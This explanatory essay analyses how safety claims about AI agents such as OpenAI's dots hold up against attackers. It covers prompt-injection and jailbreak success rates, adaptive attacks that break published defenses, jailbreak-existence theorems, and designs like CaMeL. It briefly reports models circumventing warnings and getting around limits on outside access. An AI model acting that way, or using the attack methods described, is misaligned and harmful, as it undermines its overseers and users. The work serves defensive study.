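OpenAI published the Astra card on September 3, 2026. On September 29 it launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that they can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, contacts its user through ChatGPT, text message, email or Slack, and often delegates work to other agents. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users choose which apps to connect and can write their own rules for what a dot may do. Dots therefore come in many configurations.

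The original card's findings about the weights, including the rating of Astra's cybersecurity capability as Critical, applied to dots from the start, but its findings about products did not. For example, the simulation of employees' coding tasks had Astra write one final turn in Codex, whereas a dot keeps working as new messages arrive and looks for things to do. OpenAI didn't treat the September 3 claims as sufficient for dots. It added an appendix on launch day, and its leadership separately determined that the safeguards were adequate.

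For dangerous capabilities, the appendix refers back to the ratings in the main card. Those ratings still hold for cybersecurity, where Astra had already reached the top threshold, but they may not hold for biology. OpenAI rates Astra as High there, not Critical, and more working time and helper agents might bring out abilities that shorter tests missed.

Most of the new tests concern what is different about dots. OpenAI sent each of 100 simulated dots 500 emails, a third of them written by an automated attacker, and saw no successful attack. Counting each dot as one trial, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3% per 500 emails of this kind. Another attacker kept refining a single email and failed in all 2,638 attempts. Human testers found problems with sensitive disclosures and with when dots ask for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which fixed the problems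 in the scenarios it retested. It says some vulnerabilities remain, but that exploiting them usually took a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

In some tests, dots did at least as well as Astra in Codex. Their rate of severe misalignment on difficult workplace tasks was 0.84%, slightly lower than in Codex. Another test included a message board where other agents urged the tested agent to misbehave. In the original evaluation, Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. Dots, whose confirmation policy restricts such contact, never engaged with it. A new surface can therefore be safer than the old one if its builder adapts the instructions to it.

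OpenAI also gave Astra deadlines ranging from four minutes to a year of simulated time. Astra tried to get around a warning in 15% to 17% of runs, whatever the deadline. This suggests that a longer deadline alone doesn't make the model more likely to do so. But Astra had a tool for waiting, so a simulated year didn't fill its context with a year of messages. OpenAI adds that the one-year setting was less like the model's training, and that the slightly lower rate there may only mean Astra did less.

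Episodes in which permissions changed during the work were harder. Dots handled 45 of 49 correctly, including all 17 in which the change was explicit. In a related test, a dot worked through a series of tasks whose limits often changed without the user saying so, so it had to infer them from business records and earlier decisions. No run had a severe breach. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with seven tasks and 19.7% of runs with twelve.

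If each task carried the same independent risk, the seven-task result would imply a rate of about 14% for twelve tasks. The actual figure is higher, perhaps because the risk per task grows as unrelated work accumulates in the context. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs, though, so chance could account for some of the gap. Someone who lets a dot handle their email and recurring work could give it more than twelve tasks in a day, and the appendix includes no violation rate for longer series.

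## Contexts chosen to make the model fail

Unlike a user who gives a dot twelve tasks, an attacker is trying to make the model misbehave and can choose its contexts. Suppose a model fails in one context out of a trillion. If contexts arrived at random, a company with 100 million conversations a day would wait about 27 years for a failure, on average. An attacker who finds a failing context can send it every day and share it with others.

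An average-case claim concerns the mean of f(c), the probability of failure in context c. Against an attacker, two other quantities matter: the largest f(c) over all contexts, which determines whether a successful attack exists, and the largest f(c) over the contexts the attacker can find with the time, money and attempts available. Tests on randomly drawn contexts don't estimate either one. The bound on distribution shift doesn't help, because the attacker can put all the probability on a context that the tests would almost never have included, which makes M enormous.

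### A theorem about prompts that exist

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a result about existence. They give every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behavior, such as politeness, and measure a model by its expected score. They then write the probability that the model assigns to any text as a mixture of two components:

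P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the component of the model that behaves badly, P₊ is the component that behaves well, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model has read anything. The idea is that the model keeps some probability of writing like each of the many sources in its training data, some of which were toxic. Safety training makes α small but, on this account, not zero.

A prompt changes the weights, in the way that an anonymous letter gives evidence about which of two people wrote it. After a prompt s, the odds in favor of the bad component are

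[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

Text that is much more typical of P₋ than of P₊ therefore shifts the weight toward P₋, and the model continues accordingly.

The theorem requires the expected score of P₋ to be at most some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. It also requires the two components to be "β-distinguishable", which means that when the text so far comes from P₋, the next sentence from P₋ raises the logarithm of the odds by more than β on average. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by roughly e^β or more.

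If β = 1 and a bad component starts at odds of one in a million, each sentence multiplies those odds by e, about 2.72. The odds become even after ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 sentences, so about 14 are enough. After 20 sentences, the odds are nearly 500 to 1 in favor of bad behavior.

In the full theorem, for any ε above zero, some prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the model's expected score below γ + ε. With ε = 0.01, the example requires 20 sentences. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only about seven sentences.

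Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common protections. If a fixed prompt tells the model to behave well, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to its length. If software draws n replies and keeps the best one, the attacker needs only (log n)/β more sentences. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies are evidence for P₊, so the user has to write more than they would in a single prompt. Bad replies would have the opposite effect, which fits the decline Salmani and Lewis measured over long conversations.

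### Do the premises hold?

Writing the model as a mixture assumes very little, because any distribution can be split into two. The demanding assumption is that P₋ stays bad after every possible text. Suppose P₋ writes a bad sentence at least half the time in any context, while the whole model does so at most 1% of the time in any context. A run of ten bad sentences would then have a probability of at least 1 in 1,024 under P₋ and at most 1 in 10^20 under the whole model. So α could not exceed about 10^-17, and longer runs push that limit toward zero. A model that was robust in every context could not contain such a component, so the theorem would not apply to it.

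The theorem therefore proves that a short prompt can bring out a persistently bad component if a model contains one, not that every model has a prompt that breaks it. The paper's abstract describes the result as covering any behavior with a nonzero probability, "within the limits of this framework". That qualification can exclude a model that produces an occasional bad sentence and then recovers. The behavior has a nonzero probability in such a model, but the model may have no persistently bad component.

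Nobody knows how to extract the components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues tested the theory with stand-ins based on the chat version of Llama 2 13B, one of them trained to behave badly. For agreeableness, they estimated β at about 20. The chat model's behavior turned bad after a few sentences, close to the length the theory predicted, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. These results are decent evidence for the mechanism in a model from 2023, but much weaker evidence that a 2026 model has a comparable component for something like weapons advice, which developers train against far harder than they do against disagreeableness.

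In the same experiments, β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the version without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that this training makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behavior, so a short prompt can still bring it out. If the difference between the good and bad components shrank as the text got longer, the prompt length needed to bring out bad behavior could increase faster than the logarithm of the bad component's rarity.

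A prompt can also exist without anyone being able to find it. Fourteen sentences of 20 tokens make 280 tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10^1,400 texts of that length, too many to search blindly. Wolf and colleagues prove that most sufficiently long texts drawn from P₋ would work, but an attacker has no access to P₋. An imperfect substitute for P₋ was good enough in their experiments, so this obstacle may be smaller than it seems.

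Later theory has approached the problem from several directions:

- *Mission Impossible* (2024) limits how far an attacker can shift the model's output, and derives a minimum probability that such an attacker finds a jailbreak. The probability rises with the power the attacker is assumed to have, so the result depends heavily on that assumption.
- *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) doesn't need a mixture. It asks whether a network is surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. The analysis treats outputs as vectors of real numbers. Text can supply only certain inputs, so a mathematical input that produces a harmful output need not correspond to anything a user could type.
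- *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) uses a similar mixture for models that also take images. If w is the weight of the harmful mode after the prompt, the chance of a harmful output is w·p_h + (1 − w)·p_s, where p_h and p_s are the chances in the harmful and safe modes. Even an attacker who pushed w to 1 would succeed only with probability p_h.

Finite context windows offer little protection. Wolf and colleagues note that their framework can account for a maximum length, but 20 sentences fit in any current window. With the values they estimated, a 200-sentence system prompt would raise the prompt length guaranteed to make the model fail to between 400 and 650 sentences, which is still a small part of a million-token window. A product that accepted only very short messages might be safer, but few products could work that way.

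A better objection is that the theorem covers only the text the model would produce, while a product may also have safeguards outside the model, such as a classifier that withholds the reply or a monitor that ends the session. The result about keeping the best of n replies covers one kind of outside check, but that check always lets one reply through, and a classifier can block them all. The attacker then has to get past the classifier too, and the theorem doesn't imply that a single prompt can both produce the bad reply and get it past the classifier. Other theorems, with other assumptions, limit what a filter can achieve by judging the meaning of a text. This theorem is a good reason to distrust a claim that the weights alone will behave well in every context, but it doesn't give much basis for predicting that a particular product will fail.

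### Claims tied to an attacker's budget

Developers can't rule out that a successful attack exists, so they report how much effort their models withstood. Such a claim applies to a specific attacker budget, which is the number of attempts or the time and resources that the attacker is assumed to have.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

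1 − (1 − p)^k

OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of the attacks in an internal test of instructions hidden in outside content. By this formula, an attacker with the remaining 0.21% chance of success per attempt would have a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula can be badly wrong. In the coding tests described earlier, the weaker of Anthropic's two automated attackers had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. If the attempts were independent and p were the same everywhere, each scenario would have about four chances in a billion of withstanding all 200, yet nine of the 40 did. The attacker succeeded often in some scenarios and rarely or never in others, a difference that can't be seen in the average.

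In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) work out how such differences change the curve. They used earlier data from attempts to jailbreak several commercial and open models with 159 harmful requests. For any single request, the chance that all k attempts fail falls exponentially with k, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests can fall much more slowly, as a power of k, because the attacker soon succeeds on the easy requests and only the hard ones remain.

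Suppose 10% of attempts succeed on half of the requests and 0.01% succeed on the other half. The average is about 5%, for which the formula gives a 99.4% success rate after 100 attempts. The true rate is about 50%, because 100 attempts succeed at least once on nearly all of the easy half but only 1% of the hard half.

Attempts can also affect one another. An attacker may learn from the model's refusals, which gives later attempts a better chance. A developer who notices the attempts may close the attacker's account. After a success, the attacker can often reuse what worked, so a second harmful answer takes almost no extra effort.

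Evaluators would like to test a small number of attempts per request and predict the result for a large number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the success probabilities of different requests. The share of requests for which all N attempts fail then shrinks roughly as N^-a, where a comes from the fit. If 100 attempts all fail for 30% of requests and a is 0.4, then 1,000 attempts would all fail for about 12%. With 100 attempts per request, their predictions for 1,000 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

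In one test by Feng and colleagues on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that did worse than another on the first attempt had overtaken it by the 15th. A one-attempt success rate is therefore a poor guide to which attack is more dangerous. They also warn that each fitted curve holds only for the attacker, model, judge and set of requests that produced it.

Researchers disagree about how success rates grow with the number of attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that they do not follow a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that success grows faster once the number of attempts is very large, and the paper suggests that this comes from the limited size of the datasets. Once an attacker has enough attempts for the hardest request in a small dataset, there are no harder requests to slow the growth. A rate measured at 100 attempts can support an estimate for 1,000, but it is weak evidence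 about the rate at a million.

### What the developers' budgets cover

OpenAI's worst-case measure for Astra counts a pass only if the model holds out against all n attempts. The pass rate can only fall as n grows, so a score means little without its n. The attackers hold conversations with the model and change their approach in response to its answers. OpenAI plots the pass rate against n and finds that Astra does better than earlier models. It considers this promising because the attackers were quite different from those it used in training. OpenAI ran this test without its production safeguards, which would make a successful jailbreak much harder.

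OpenAI tested resistance to prompt injection with Gray Swan, a company that develops tools for testing AI systems by attacking them. The test used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. In scenarios like these, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic gives results at three budgets for a similar Gray Swan benchmark, with 1,804 attacks:

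| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The first column alone could make Fable 5's problem look negligible. If the attempts were independent, the 0.6% would grow to about 8.6% after 15 attempts, but here too the actual curve rises more slowly. Fable 5.1's 1.0% and Astra's 8.5% suggest that Fable 5.1 is more robust, but the sets of attacks and the safeguards were not identical. Anthropic also notes that models targeted in the competitions that supplied the attacks tend to do worse, because the attackers tailored their attempts to those models.

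Anthropic's internal test of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards gives an automated attacker 400 calls to the model. The attacker learns when a safeguard has blocked it and can return to an earlier point to try again, and a program checks whether it achieved a concrete goal. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. The result doesn't cover an attacker who makes 4,000 calls or has other tools. The outside testers at Trajectory Labs never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. They did end up with one in four sessions, but a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results on their own. The stated limits of a test should therefore include what else the attacker has, as well as the number of attempts.

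Attackers who work in different ways can be compared by how much they spend. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. It found one for Grok 4.5 and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each for less than $300.

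FAR.AI calls the result for the stronger models "not a certificate of safety". It withheld some attacks from the test, and its prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. Many people who might want to cause serious harm could also afford $14,000, so the figure is more useful for telling strong safeguards from weak ones than for showing that the strong ones are enough.

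*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's technical report, calculates the average price of a jailbreak by dividing total spending by the number found, but notes that an attacker may need only one. If $30,000 turned up 100 jailbreaks, the average price would be $300. But if all 100 were minor variants of a single discovery, the first could have cost far more. The report therefore also estimates the cost of finding one.

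Grading errors also matter, because missed jailbreaks make a model look harder to break than it is. People who checked a sample of responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the automated grader had missed 21 of 85 successful jailbreaks. The samples for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no successful jailbreaks, so the checkers could not measure how often the grader misses them for those models.

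*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the attack budget in computing operations, so an attempt that takes little compute doesn't count the same as one that takes a lot. It used no attacks adapted to particular defenses, and predicts that such attacks would show models to be less robust than its results suggest.

Estimating risk from a budget also requires information about attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how to combine the two. The developer first estimates how long a novice would need to cause a given harm with an unprotected model, and how much time such people are willing to spend. Safeguard tests then measure how much time the protections add. If the protections raise the time needed from ten hours to 200, the remaining risk comes from people who would spend 200 hours and from those who could do the harm without the model. The tests can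 measure the added hours fairly well, but the final estimate depends just as much on how many people would spend them, which is much harder to know.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Trying 1,000 attacks from an old list is a much weaker test than letting someone who studies the defense make 1,000 attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) measured the difference on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates. With attacks adapted to each defense, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. For two defenses against prompt injection, it rose from as low as 1% on a fixed set of attacks to more than 95%. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants, and people succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

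Timing explains much of this. A fixed set contains attacks that worked on earlier models. Those attacks are already public when a developer builds a new defense, so the defense may block them by recognizing their particular features without removing the underlying weakness. Someone who attacks after the defense is built can look for what it misses. Security engineers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows how a system works, because a defense that depends on the attacker's ignorance fails when the design leaks.

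Passing a test is evidence of robustness only if the test would probably have found a weakness if one existed. All 12 defenses had weaknesses, and most had passed their original tests, so those tests could hardly distinguish a strong defense from a weak one. If an attacker with a record of breaking similar systems fails, that is stronger evidence, but it isn't proof, because a better attacker might succeed.

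Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defenses could be broken, rather than how much effort that would take, so they gave their attackers large computing budgets and, in some cases, access to the model's internals. They also tested each defense in isolation, while companies combine several and can ban users. Their 90% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often attacks on a commercial product succeed. It does show that even when attacks from a fixed set almost never succeed, a determined attacker's success rate could be almost anything.

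Fixed sets also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set contains prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI says this is why GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol do worse on it than Astra, so part of Astra's lead comes from how the set was made. To check whether Astra could resist attacks beyond those used in its training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. That makes the set a better test of generalization, but the prompts still don't change in response to Astra's behavior.

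Some tests fall between the two types. The weaker attacker in Anthropic's coding tests had practiced on the test scenarios, but only against earlier Claude models, and was then used unchanged against Fable 5.1. Gray Swan's stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded about six times as often, so the lower success rate depended on the attacker as much as on the defense.

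Outside researchers have trouble checking such results. *Position* (2025), which argues that research on attacks and defenses for language models is making no progress, notes that companies may update the models behind their APIs whenever new attacks appear. A researcher who repeats an attack a month later may therefore be testing a different system, and can't easily tell whether the developer has fixed the weakness or only blocked the published examples.

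## Guarantees that hold whatever the context

Testing a model doesn't establish what it would do in contexts nobody tried. Some guarantees don't depend on running the model, and the strongest of these are about what its output can cause, whatever the model writes.

### Limits enforced outside the model

A language model only produces text, and other software has to act on that text to send an email or move money. If this software carries out only actions in an allowed set S, every resulting action is in S, whatever the context c or the model's output. So if the required property is "no action outside S", f(c) = 0 for every c. This is a worst-case claim, of a kind that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes about its model's behavior. It doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it still holds after a jailbreak, retraining or a change of model.

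An agent without an email tool can't send email, and an agent on a machine with no network connection can't upload a file. A spending limit caps the total loss, provided the software counts each payment before making it and the agent has no other way to pay. A rate limit caps how many attempts an attacker can make per day from one account.

These properties are narrow. A coding agent with no network access can still delete any file it has permission to delete, or write insecure code that a person later runs. The enforcing software also has to withstand the model. OpenAI's long-running model got around limits on its outside access, and OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability at its top level. Models like these make it necessary to have separate evidence that the sandbox has no exploitable flaw. Enforcing a limit in software is still better than relying on the model to respect it, because a permission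 check can be short enough for people to inspect or even prove correct, which nobody can do with billions of weights.

Many tasks need the dangerous tool at some point, so a less drastic limit removes it only when the danger begins. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) considers an assistant that looks up its user's account number and then summarizes an email from a stranger. If the email contains an injection and the assistant can fetch web pages, it may leak the number in a web request. A "fence" prevents this by removing the web tool as soon as the assistant reads untrusted text.

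To state what the fence guarantees, Dongol defines a leak by comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can't use it to distinguish any two values of the user's data that the reference agent would keep indistinguishable. A rule that nothing private ever reaches a stranger would be too strict, because a calendar assistant is supposed to tell people when its user is free.

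Dongol proves that an agent is secure in this sense if the fence removes every tool an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores them. The theorem covers every plan, every untrusted text and nearly every way a model might obey an injection. It assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, and that neither the secrets nor the calls the fence has blocked affect when the model obeys. Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a proof, has verified the theorem.

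The theorem applies only to agents that make a plan before reading anything untrusted, not to those that choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. It also covers only leaks, so an injection that made the agent delete something would not count as a failure. It assumes that every tool call and every read passes through the monitoring software, so it doesn't cover an agent with an unmonitored browser. If the restrictions remove an assistant's email tool, the assistant can't answer the message it has just read. Even an agent whose every call was blocked would count as secure, so developers have to check usefulness separately.

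Other limits can hold exactly as stated and still fail to protect the user. Suppose the software allows one outgoing message per run. If the agent reads a malicious email before it sends its planned reply, the injection can make it send a secret in that one message instead. Asking the user to approve the email tool has the same weakness, because the injected message may go out first. Asking the user to approve the exact message fixes this, but an attacker who can time the replies may still learn whether a secret matches the approved text.

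### Agents whose plan untrusted text can't change

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, generalize the idea behind the fence. Once an agent has read untrusted input, its design should make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John:

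1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that reads the calendar, formats the result and emails it to John's address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, the interpreter hands the text to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, which the privileged model never sees.
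4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tags on the inputs and allows or blocks the call.

An injection in a calendar entry can't add a step to this program, because the program was complete before anyone opened the calendar. The injection can still change the text that John receives, since that text comes from the calendar. Separating the two models thus protects the control flow (which steps run, and in what order), while the tags and policies are meant to protect the data flow (what goes into each step).

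*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) notes that CaMeL has no soundness theorem, so its protection of data flow is unproven, and describes two ways secrets can escape its tags. In one, a program changes a variable only if a secret condition is true. CaMeL marks the variable as secret when the program changes it. If the program skips the change, the variable keeps its public tag, even though its value now reveals that the condition was false.

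Garby and colleagues built a programming language for agents that closes such gaps, and proved in the proof assistant Lean that it guarantees a form of noninterference. People without access to the secrets see outputs with the same probabilities whatever the secrets are, though they may be able to infer something from whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run. A second version holds even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. Both versions assume that the developer has labeled the data sources correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool.

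Strict data-flow rules can prevent an assistant from completing legitimate tasks. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with its policies off. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a higher completion rate of 67% for the benchmark as a whole. Many tasks require untrusted data to influence an action. For example, a person who asks an assistant to pay a bill wants the bill to determine the amount paid.

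To handle such tasks, the agent that Garby and colleagues built can "endorse" a piece of untrusted data, which means declaring it trusted. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Blocking the endorsement would have stopped the attack, but also made the task impossible with the original file.

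Another task asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program in which the file's text determined which tools to use. With the policies off, an injection succeeded without changing the program, because the program was already written to carry out whatever instructions the file contained.

The design also treats the user's request as fully trusted, so it doesn't address jailbreaks. Tallam and Miller point out that it doesn't check the agent's final output either. A summary could repeat a malicious instruction from a document, and a person might carry it out.

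CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. A policy function can check an action like "send email", but it has little to check in "click here", whose meaning depends on what is on the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model write a program with branches for everything that might appear on the screen. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. An attacker can't add a branch to the program, but a misleading screen can send it down the wrong one, for example to a malicious website. The researchers left out data-flow policies and expect any defense against this for screen-based agents to be probabilistic. In response, *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) has the planner fix in advance the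 allowed destinations and tools for each branch, and separate software outside the model checks every outgoing request against that list.

Software can also examine a fixed program before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues translate CaMeL's programs into a form that lets a checker test a rule, such as "never disconnect a machine without approval", on every possible path through the program. The translation includes some paths that could never occur, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe program, which is a less serious error than approving an unsafe one.

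### Certificates for the model's own output

None of these designs limits what the model writes. Researchers have also tried to prove things about that text, and their results differ mainly in which contexts they cover.

The smallest set of contexts a guarantee can cover is a single prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability p that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt, given a maximum answer length and a classifier that labels answers as harmful or harmless. The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. The tree is too large to search completely, but p is at least the sum of the probabilities of the harmful answers that a search finds.

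In one test, researchers gave Llama 3.2 3B a request it should refuse. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens produced no harmful answers, which put the probability of a harmful answer below 5.2% with 95% confidence. A search with the same budget proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. This lower bound is certain, but it proves that harmful answers are possible. A safety claim needs the upper bound, which is only statistical. The classifier in this test was a list of three chemicals, so "harmful" meant that the answer named one of them.

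*BEAVER* (2025) extends per-prompt bounds to a distribution of prompts. It computes deterministic bounds for each of 300 prompts drawn at random, then estimates what share of the whole distribution is risky. In one distribution of adversarial contexts about privacy, at least 42% were risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence. The same method would work for a distribution of whole conversations, if someone specified how to generate them. It would measure each context more carefully, but the claim would still be about the average case, so it wouldn't cover an attacker.

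A method called erase-and-check guarantees that a harmful prompt will be blocked whatever an attacker adds to the end of it, up to a limit of d tokens. The method runs a filter on the full text, then on the text without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d, and blocks the text if the filter flags any version. One of these versions is the original prompt. The guarantee therefore covers every harmful prompt that the filter catches in its plain form, as long as the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text.

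This takes only d + 1 checks, but the number grows quickly if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. A text of 100 tokens with up to 10 scattered insertions requires checking more than 19 trillion versions. The method also blocks a harmless text if any shortened version of it looks harmful, so a larger d tends to cause more false alarms. It also doesn't cover rewording, which made a large difference in the tests by Angell and colleagues.

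Risk compounds from turn to turn in certificates for conversations, as it does in test results. Suppose each turn is safe with probability at least p, whatever state the conversation has reached and for every disturbance up to a stated size. Then k turns are all safe with probability at least p^k, even if the turns aren't independent, because p is the worst case. This bound soon becomes too low to be useful as k grows. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gets a better bound by sorting the states of a conversation into "modes" and bounding the risk within each mode and in each move between them. The certificate covers every feasible path through the modes, so its value depends on how well the modes describe real conversations.

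### Defenses that have to be learned

Some defenses come with a theorem but don't guarantee anything about the text the model writes. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents one called BarrierSteer. It trains a small network on a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally at each token, to separate safe responses from harmful ones. The network defines a function b, where b(h) ≥ 0 means that the hidden state h counts as safe. While the model writes, the software checks each state and pushes it back toward the safe region if it has left.

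A theorem from control theory guarantees that, under some local approximations, a state inside the region stays there and a state outside it moves closer. But the region is only the set of states that the trained network classifies as safe. If a harmful answer produces hidden states that the network classifies as safe, the theorem still holds and the user still gets the answer. Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees depend on how well the network has learned the intended property and are not strict worst-case guarantees for generated text.

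In their experiments on four models, attacks of the kinds used in training succeeded 0% to 1.3% of the time. An attack that adapted to the defense succeeded 1.6% of the time on Llama 2 7B but 53% of the time on Gemma 2 9B. On Qwen2-1.5B, the strongest setting cut the adaptive attack's success rate from about 25% to 3%, but raised the model's refusal rate on a set of harmless requests from 29% to 77%.

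Dongol reaches a similar conclusion about "spotlighting", a technique that marks untrusted text to signal that the model should not obey it. The technique is secure if the model never obeys the marked text, but that is a claim about the model's behavior, which the proof can't establish.

### Why no filter can guarantee control over meaning

A developer might instead leave the model unchanged and add a filter that blocks any output with a harmful meaning. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no such filter can give a guarantee. Their main theorem assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher, and that a transformed text is as harmful as the original if the recipient can reverse the transformation.

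Suppose the filter permits some outputs and forbids others. Given a permitted text x and a forbidden text y, some reversible rule turns y into x. A filter that sees only x can't distinguish an ordinary x from an encoded y, so if the user might know how to decode it, the filter has to forbid x as well. The same applies to every permitted text, so a filter that is never wrong must either forbid everything or permit everything.

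The filter could also inspect the user's instructions. Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to this case. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Instructions to a model can include programs, so in general the only way to find out what the instructions produce is to run them.

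The last argument is that a harmful whole can consist of harmless parts and a structure for combining them. A user who knows the structure can ask for the parts in separate conversations. Because the parts have no hidden meanings, even a filter that understood every text perfectly would have no reason to block any of them.

The all-or-nothing theorem treats every possible decoding of an output as a real threat, however unlikely. A bread recipe could be a coded message, but it almost never is, and a filter that acts on probabilities can block most harmful outputs while permitting most recipes. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee but not a low error rate. It also assumes that the filter sees only the output, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict result doesn't apply to a filter that reads inputs and outputs together.

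The assumption that models can apply any transformation was doubtful in 2023 and is more plausible for current models with code tools. A model that can encode a harmful text may still refuse to, but then the guarantee depends on the weights again, and the theorem by Wolf and colleagues gives a reason to distrust such a guarantee.

Rice's theorem is about programs with unlimited memory, so strictly it doesn't apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues note. Deciding what an unfamiliar program does is still hard in practice. To be safe, a filter could reject every program it can't analyze, but it would then reject a lot of harmless code.

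The argument about harmless parts is the strongest, but it applies only to a user who knows how the parts fit together and doesn't have them. A filter that permits single letters, for example, provides no harmful information, because anyone who can arrange them into a harmful text already knows the text. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) makes the parts harder to collect by scoring a whole session instead of each message. A session's score still doesn't cover the user's other accounts, or what the user gets from another company's model. The one complete exploit in Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1 relied on a second model in a similar way.

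Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, and control who has access and what an output can trigger. Software can enforce these controls exactly, because it doesn't have to interpret what the text means. To enforce "no payments", it only needs to recognize a payment request, whatever the surrounding text says.

### Inability claims and their margins

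A claim that a model can't do something harmful may fail in an untested context, even though it doesn't depend on good behavior, because what a model can do depends partly on what its context contains. Garby and colleagues invented a programming language that was too new for models to have learned in training. They gave GPT-5.2 a summary of the syntax and returned the error message each time its code failed to parse. On the third attempt, it wrote a working program for computing factorials. A test without the summary and the error messages would probably have shown that the model couldn't write programs in this language.

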